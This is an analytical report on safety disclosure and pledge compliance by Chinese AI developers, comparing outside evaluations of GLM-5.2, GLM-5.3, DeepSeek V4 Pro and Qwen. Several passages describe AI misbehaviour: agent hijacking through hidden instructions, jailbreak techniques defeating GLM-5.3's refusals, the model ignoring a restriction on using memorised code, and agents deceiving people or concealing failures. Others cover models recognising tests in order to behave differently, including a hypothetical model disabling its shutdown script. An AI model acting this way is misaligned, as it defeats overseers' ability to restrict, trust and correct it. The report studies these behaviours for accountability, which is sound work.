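GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is weak evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon. Zhipu could still have published this kind of result, since it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it tested for biological risks.

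Zhipu also disclosed nothing about how well GLM-5.2 resists agent hijacking, where outside testing found some good news. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it carries out the attacker's task. In CAISI's tests, publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. The model also resisted new attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the American closed models. Zhipu could have used this result to attract customers, so its omission suggests that the company may not have run such a test, and that it doesn't leave out only unfavorable information.

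Zhipu did not disclose GLM-5.2's hacking scores in its documents until 14 August, more than five weeks after CAISI had finished its assessment.

### Hacking scores for GLM-5.3

Zhipu published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 at launch, and two government bodies have since repeated one of the tests. The blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the ExploitBench score from CAISI's 17 September assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

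| ExploitBench result from | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | 61.1% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest, probably because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. The three sets of results otherwise agree closely. Zhipu's score was accurate, and the big improvement over GLM-5.2 was real.

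In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level, where an attacker can control what the program does next, on 8 of the 41 flaws. In seven of these it could run arbitrary code. Opus 4.8 reached that level once and GLM-5.2 never did. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, which many criminal groups could afford.

Anthropic used a stricter measure that counted only complete attacks. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56. On another set of 100 tasks, based on open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that chance could explain them.

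### What a high score leaves open

The Japanese institute warned against reading too much into these scores. It tested V8 by itself, without the further protections of a real browser. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included explanations of them or even working attacks. The results don't show that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws.

This second problem affects every tester that uses ExploitBench, so the close agreement between Zhipu, CAISI and the Japanese institute doesn't resolve it. Irregular found signs of the same problem in a different test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs examined.

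One of Anthropic's experiments partly answers both objections. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This was a single session, run by a competitor with expert staff, but the result is hard to explain by memory alone.

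Anthropic also tested the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. At Zhipu's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. So a developer that publishes hacking results for only its largest model may leave out a smaller model that is cheaper to run and still dangerous.

### A test that nearly went wrong

The Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion about GLM-5.3. In its first run, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, or 3.8%, well below GLM-5.2. The testers then read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks.

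The institute changed three settings that control how the testing software handles a model's reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 points, and every task now had at least one submission. It couldn't tell which of the three changes had caused the improvement.

A developer could make the same mistake in good faith. If Zhipu had published 3.8% as its only hacking result and said that GLM-5.3 was safer than its predecessor, the claim would have been badly wrong. This is a strong reason to publish the method along with the score, because a reader who knew that the model had skipped most of the tasks would have ignored the result.

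The institute also noted that people who download a model can choose their own tools and settings, so failing to find an ability in one test doesn't prove the model lacks it.

### The distance to the American models

Testers differ more on how far behind GLM-5.3 is. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a US government estimate of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

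The gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models is smaller in Zhipu's model card than in CAISI's results. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 completed 15% of tasks in six hours and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34%. CAISI reported 9.4% for GLM-5.3 and 44.4% for the best American model. On ExploitBench, the best American score in CAISI's results is 100%, while the highest score in Zhipu's card is 78%.

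CAISI and Zhipu each have a reason to prefer their own results, but access probably explains part of the difference. CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which Zhipu may not have been able to do. They may also have used different time limits or tested different American models.

A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.2. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote itself. Zhipu's comparisons with competitors seem less reliable than the scores it reports for its own models.

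### Safeguards that gave way

Zhipu and vetted security partners spent two weeks assessing GLM-5.3's safety, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but Zhipu published no figures on how well the model's protections worked.

In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried three simple techniques on GLM-5.3 in simulated tests, and the model went along with the harmful task in 64%, 92% and 100% of cases. Without these techniques, it refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, so a reader who saw only that refusal rate would have thought the model was quite safe.

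None of the three techniques worked on Claude, Anthropic's own model. Two of them need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. They would work much less well on any closed model, so they mainly measure the effect of releasing weights. The technique with the 64% success rate allows a fairer comparison, since Anthropic could also try it on Claude, which refused.

Anthropic's description of the release also favours its own position. It wrote that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" but, according to Vonk, didn't mention the two-week delay. Vonk argues that both companies could be right, because Zhipu may have built in refusals that were easy to remove. He also points out that Anthropic profits from the idea that closed models are safer.

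Other testers' results support the competitor's finding. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI saw no refusals when it asked GLM-5.2 to build attacks.

The most important omission from Zhipu's documents is probably that a simple technique defeats the safeguards most of the time. Zhipu's warning about losing control of the weights would have led a careful reader to expect some weakness, but not to know how often the safeguards fail. With that figure, a small hosting company could have decided in August to add its own filters.

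### Longer attacks and broken instructions

Benchmarks such as ExploitBench test one step of an attack, but Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could combine the steps. Pogorelec describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures.

GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, which Irregular called the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one machine to another, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. This measure gives a model that succeeds once in many attempts the same credit as one that succeeds every time, though the difference may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying.

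OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

Irregular also found behavior closer to loss of control. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and it used that code to reach correct answers. This harmed no one, but a company that lets an agent work on its servers needs to know whether the agent obeys restrictions, and Zhipu's model card gives no figure for how often GLM-5.3 does.

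In a report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters said it had found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped their operators' control.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The study by Britain's AISI supplies some of the information that DeepSeek left out when it launched V4 Pro in April 2026. On AISI's 70 short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, a closed model from five months earlier. It did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

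CAISI also tested V4 Pro in its GLM-5.2 assessment, for comparison. It estimated that V4 Pro could solve about 32% of the hacking puzzles, against 39.3% for GLM-5.2. Both institutes therefore rank V4 Pro below GLM-5.2. Concordia AI later found much the same about the August version.

The hacking ability that DeepSeek didn't disclose thus seems to have been moderate and already available elsewhere. Its low cost is a bigger concern. AISI estimated that one run of the network attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run.

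V4 Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's short tasks, but its refusals did not persist. CAISI found that other Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. It doesn't name them in its summary, but V4 Pro was probably one, since the only Chinese developers mentioned in the methods section are Zhipu and DeepSeek.

### Qwen

The evidence about Qwen is weaker. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a developer whose models are slightly behind the leader can be overlooked.

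The most useful outside results for Qwen are probably CAICT's anonymous coding ratings and Cohere's report that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to Beijing. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and its report covers one incident involving a smaller model. A company could not use either result to determine whether Qwen3.8-Max could help someone break into its network.

Zhipu's model is better known for hacking, but Alibaba's missing disclosures may matter more than Zhipu's because readers can check Zhipu's claims about GLM-5.3 against several independent results.

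### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a further weakness in all of this evidence. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a study that Neo Research published in June 2026. The lab put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, using a test that Anthropic originally developed.

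Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80% on this measure. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

Safety results can change a lot when a model detects signs of a test. Suppose a model disables its shutdown script in 30% of the cases it treats as real, but in only 2% of those it treats as possible tests. If it treats half of the evaluation cases as possible tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 16%. In everyday use, where there are fewer signs of a test, the rate could be close to 30%.

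Hacking scores are less distorted than refusal rates when a model suspects it is being tested. A model can fail on purpose, but it can't fake a working attack, so the ExploitBench results are a minimum for what GLM-5.3 can do under the testers' conditions. Refusal rates could be wrong in either direction. GLM-5.3 might have refused some of Irregular's tasks if it had believed the networks were real, or it might refuse less in real use because it is more cautious during tests.

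Recognising that it is being tested can change a model's behaviour, which matters most for loss-of-control tests because they measure what a model tends to do. Publishing more results wouldn't solve this problem, since it affects published and unpublished results equally. But a developer could report how often its model seemed to recognise the test, as Concordia AI did for V4 Pro, to help readers decide how far to trust a reassuring score.

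### What readers of the developers' documents missed

Zhipu's launch material in August disclosed the most urgent fact about GLM-5.3 for security teams, that a model anyone could soon download was much better at building attacks than its predecessor. It did not disclose that the model's refusals take little effort to bypass, that the model can sometimes carry an attack through a whole network, or that it ignores some instructions.

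The same team would have learned much less about V4 Pro in April or GLM-5.2 in June. The developers' documents contained no useful measure of either model's hacking ability, so the team would not have known that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time.

Outside testers can fill such gaps, but only after a delay. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic took 32 days, and the Japanese institute took 63. On 2 October, five weeks after GLM-5.3 became available to download, the Japanese institute was still reporting that advanced attack-building ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It had based that conclusion on GLM-5.2.

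## Whether the companies have broken their pledges

To show that a company broke its pledge, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The company signed the pledge.
2. The pledge requires it to publish a particular thing.
3. The company has not published that thing.
4. No exception applies.

If any of the four claims is false, the company may still deserve criticism, but not for breaking a promise. The critic also has to name the missing publication, because a company can keep one promise in a pledge and break another. The argument is strongest against Zhipu when the missing publication is its safety framework.

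### Zhipu's safety framework

The Seoul commitments are voluntary and no court would enforce them, but this only means that Zhipu was free not to sign. It did sign, and its chief executive took some of the credit in the UK government's announcement.

Zhipu's best objection to the second premise is that it had no frontier model in February 2025. This had some merit at the time, since most of its strongest models came later. But the organisers expected a framework from every signatory. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper from the month before the Paris summit, already describes all sixteen original signatories as committed to a framework by the summit. The objection no longer held by August 2026, when Zhipu was comparing GLM-5.3 with the best American models.

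The third premise used to be the hardest to establish, because Zhipu said in 2025 that it had published a framework. But in the survey for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Zhipu chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". A company has little reason to say this if it isn't true. In 2025, Zhipu may have misread the question or counted an internal document. It could also have published a framework after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, but the GLM-5.3 model card doesn't mention one and there has been no sign of one since.

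Zhipu promised to publish a framework so that people outside the company could check its rules, and internal practices alone do not fulfil that promise. Zhipu might reply that it already has most of the substance of a framework, including a policy of notifying regulators about unacceptable risks. In the 2026 survey it also claimed to have held a full emergency drill within the past year, which it had not claimed in 2025. If these answers are accurate, Zhipu is in a much better position than a company that has done nothing, and it could probably write a framework fairly quickly.

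The remaining exceptions, for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, might cover a few details of a framework, but they can hardly cover the whole document when twelve other signatories have published theirs. There is also no evidence that the Chinese government forbids publication, and Zhipu's Chinese competitors have published safety documents, which weakens any argument that publishing is harder for a Chinese company. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent released an 81-page system card (a long model card) for its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek has published its risk policy.

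All four premises are true, so Zhipu broke its promise to publish a safety framework. Nearly 22 months after the deadline, it apparently still hasn't published one.

It is less clear why Zhipu missed the date. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, so indifference at the top is not an obvious explanation. The company may have had more urgent work and faced no penalty for missing the date.

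The argument is weaker for missing test results. The Seoul commitments require some public account of testing for severe risks, but probably not scores. The Future of Life Institute found a score of 43.2% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym in GLM-5's technical report, but judged it unrelated to risk assessment. Zhipu published more hacking scores for GLM-5.3, along with a warning. The third premise is therefore only partly true for that model, and Zhipu has a reasonable defence.

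### Alibaba

Alibaba didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so the only pledges it could have broken are the Alliance commitments.

The strongest case against Alibaba concerns Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba promised to tell the public about its models' capabilities, limitations and risks, yet it released one of the world's largest open-weight models without a model card or technical report. The Alliance commitments make no exception for secrecy, so Alibaba can't use secrecy as a defence.

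The pledge doesn't specify which risks a company has to mention, so the warnings in Alibaba's general rules for Qwen might satisfy it. That makes it hard to show that Alibaba left out something it had promised. Its documentation can still be fairly criticised, because a warning about medical advice is useless to someone who wants to know whether Qwen3.8-Max can write malware.

The Future of Life Institute also found no mention of biological, chemical or hacking evaluations in Alibaba's documentation for Qwen 3.5 Max. This can't be evidence of a broken pledge, because Alibaba never promised to publish such results.

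### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's position is similar. The strongest evidence against the company is R1, which it released less than a month after signing the Alliance commitments, with launch documents that contained very little about risks. Like Alibaba, DeepSeek could point to more general warnings elsewhere. It could also argue that the safety supplement it published eight months later still counts, because the pledge sets no deadline. This is a weak excuse for an open-weight developer, but the pledge's wording doesn't rule it out.

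DeepSeek's reported private evaluation of frontier risks could support a second charge if it produced research findings that the company should have shared. But the press report included no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were any such findings.

It is fairer to blame Alibaba and DeepSeek for promising too little than to hold them to a promise they avoided making. The drafters had the Seoul text available, which includes thresholds and a deadline, but produced a pledge with neither. Still, both companies signed a document with "safety" in its title and then released powerful models with almost no public evidence about severe risks. One could reasonably say that this goes against the spirit of the pledge.

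### Four verdicts

When a company has not fully and promptly kept a promise, there are four possible verdicts:

- **Not bound.** The company never made the promise.
- **Bound and late.** It published what it had promised, but after the deadline.
- **Bound and partly compliant.** It published something relevant that falls short of the promise, or the promise is too vague to show that it fell short.
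- **Bound and in breach.** The promise is clear, any deadline has passed, the company has published nothing adequate and no exception applies.

The verdicts apply to single promises:

| Promise | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds (Seoul) | In breach | Not bound | Not bound |
| Give a public account of testing for severe risks (Seoul) | Partly compliant | Not bound | Not bound |
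| Explain the role of outsiders (Seoul) | Partly compliant | Not bound | Not bound |
| Disclose safety governance measures (Alliance) | Partly compliant | Partly compliant | Kept, at least since December 2026 |
| Describe each model's capabilities, limitations and risks (Alliance) | Partly compliant | Partly compliant | Partly compliant |

The verdict on outsiders is generous to Zhipu because it accepts another organization's report as a partial public account of their role. Zhipu's own documents don't explain that role, but in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with letting outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship.

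"Partly compliant" covers a wide range. Both companies get that verdict on the last promise, although Zhipu's public warning about GLM-5.3's hacking ability was much more useful than a line in a service agreement. The Alliance text is worded so loosely that a finer scale would probably give a false impression of precision.

### A framework published two years after signing

DeepSeek published its risk policy three weeks short of two years after it signed the Alliance commitments. It had never promised such a policy, so the policy was not late, and DeepSeek deserves credit for doing more than it had to.

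If Zhipu published exactly the same document tomorrow, two and a half years after signing and almost 22 months after the deadline, it would move from "in breach" to "late". That would be an improvement, since the next GLM model would have public rules. But it wouldn't undo the breach, because Zhipu released at least five major models after the deadline, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3, and nobody outside the company could check any of them against its thresholds.

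The best verdict for Zhipu might also be "late and partly compliant". The Seoul commitments call for thresholds that let people assess whether a model has crossed them. DeepSeek's tiers would probably qualify, because anyone with the right test scores can compare two models. Its red lines are less likely to qualify, because they depend on the judgement of the company's own experts.

### A delay with private results

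Zhipu held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks to assess the model's safety, and then released them without publishing what it had found.

The delay counts in Zhipu's favour. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess a model before deploying it, and Zhipu gave up some commercial advantage to do more assessment. If it had signed only the Alliance commitments, the delay would have been a sensible way to keep its promise to take appropriate measures for open-source models.

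The risk of misuse would be a fair reason for Zhipu to keep the exact techniques from its assessment private, but a poor reason to withhold the failure rate. Zhipu could argue that, if the assessment showed that the model's refusals were easy to remove, publishing this would have encouraged people to try. But anyone who downloads the weights can try simple techniques anyway.

The verdict on Zhipu is "partly compliant". The public learned that an assessment had taken place and why, and had the hacking scores, but didn't learn how well the safeguards had worked. Zhipu could probably have kept its promise by adding one paragraph about that.

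### Testing and telling only the government

In the last case, a company tests an open-weight model thoroughly for severe risks, gives the full results to its government and publishes nothing.

A Seoul signatory that did this would have kept its promise to test, but it would still have to give the public some account of it. Critics can fairly say that it has not shown that it tested as promised, and that it has at best partly kept its promise to be transparent.

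Whether an Alliance signatory has kept its promises depends on what the tests found. If they found nothing alarming, it probably has, provided that it described the model's ordinary limitations and risks somewhere. But if the tests showed that the model could help a novice break into a hospital's network, and the company released the weights without a warning, it would have broken even the weaker pledge, because it had promised to inform the public of potential risks and knew about this one.

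An Alliance signatory can break its promise by staying silent about a severe risk, but the evidence is likely to be in files that only the company and perhaps the government can read. Reading more model cards probably won't change the verdicts on Alibaba and DeepSeek, but a leak or an official investigation could.

### What other observers concluded about the Chinese signatories

The bluntest published judgement comes from Elmgren and colleagues, who wrote in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also called compliance around the world "patchy". They didn't assess each clause, so their judgement is best read as a claim that the frameworks are missing, which is easy to confirm.

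*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) finds that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had failed to publish a framework, and that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to do so. Both findings are consistent with METR's list of published frameworks, which includes none of the three companies.

Neither supports the claim that Chinese AI companies in general have broken their safety promises. Only three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among them.

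### The record of the other Seoul signatories

Comparing METR's list from December 2025 with the names of the signatories gives the following record:

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | Did not publish one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
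| Canada | 1 | 1 | None |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **8** |

Five of the eight companies without a framework are not Chinese. They also broke their pledges by the standard used for Zhipu, unless they can show that an exception applied. Some of them might argue that they don't make frontier models, but they signed knowing what kind of models they were making.

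Still, all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that failed. If nationality made no difference, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. MiniMax and 01.AI had little time, since they joined the signatories three days before the deadline, but Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day and both appear on METR's list. The sharper divide may be between American companies and all the others. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the other nine.

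Far fewer companies were clearly on time. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, some within days of the Paris summit.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise by 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Companies that fell short may still have published some of what they promised. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, so whatever they were missing in February can reasonably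 be called late.

This record undermines the idea that missing the deadline was a failure specific to Chinese companies, but it doesn't excuse Zhipu for breaking its promise.

A company that publishes a framework hasn't necessarily kept its other promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the wording was often too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on compliance are limited and that there are no standard audits. If Zhipu published a framework as vague as some of these, it would end its clearest breach, but readers would learn little about the next GLM model.

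### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed outside assessment of the three companies, though it measures safety practices in general, not only promises. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven experts then graded nine companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They used absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

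The December 2025 edition worked in much the same way, with 35 indicators, eight companies and eight experts. The scores below are on a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
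| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |

In 2025, the reviewers advised Zhipu to publish its full framework and advised Alibaba and DeepSeek to create one. They also praised some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

By 2026 they gave less credit for this, writing that all three companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than leadership on safety. They found Zhipu more transparent than the other Chinese companies and liked its preparations for emergencies. Alibaba did better than they expected on safety benchmarks and was relatively open about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek did poorly on the benchmarks, and the institute found no mention of biological, chemical or hacking evaluations in DeepSeek's V4 documentation.

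The grades have some limits as evidence because the institute can't verify what companies tell it and admits it often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. The summer edition also closed before the GLM-5.3 delay, DeepSeek's risk policy and Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro. DeepSeek would probably get a higher grade than its F for safety frameworks today.

### Grades and broken promises

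A low grade doesn't show that a company broke a pledge. Zhipu and Alibaba both received a D- for safety frameworks in 2026, although only Zhipu had promised to publish one. Companies without a framework even gained a little credit for having signed a safety pledge, so Zhipu and Mistral benefited slightly from a promise they hadn't kept.

The three failing overall grades illustrate the same point. They went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem and not a regional one. In terms of the Seoul commitments, the three have little in common:

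- xAI signed and published a framework. Its F was partly for current harms, including reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors.
- DeepSeek never signed.
- Mistral signed and had still published no framework by June 2026, so it was in breach, like Zhipu.

The companies with the best grades also have compliance problems. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The Seoul commitments let companies revise their frameworks if they explain why. But the promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold has no exception for competition, so a framework that adds one is arguably only partly compliant.

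These companies have held back in practice despite their weaker wording. Liu reports that OpenAI paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.
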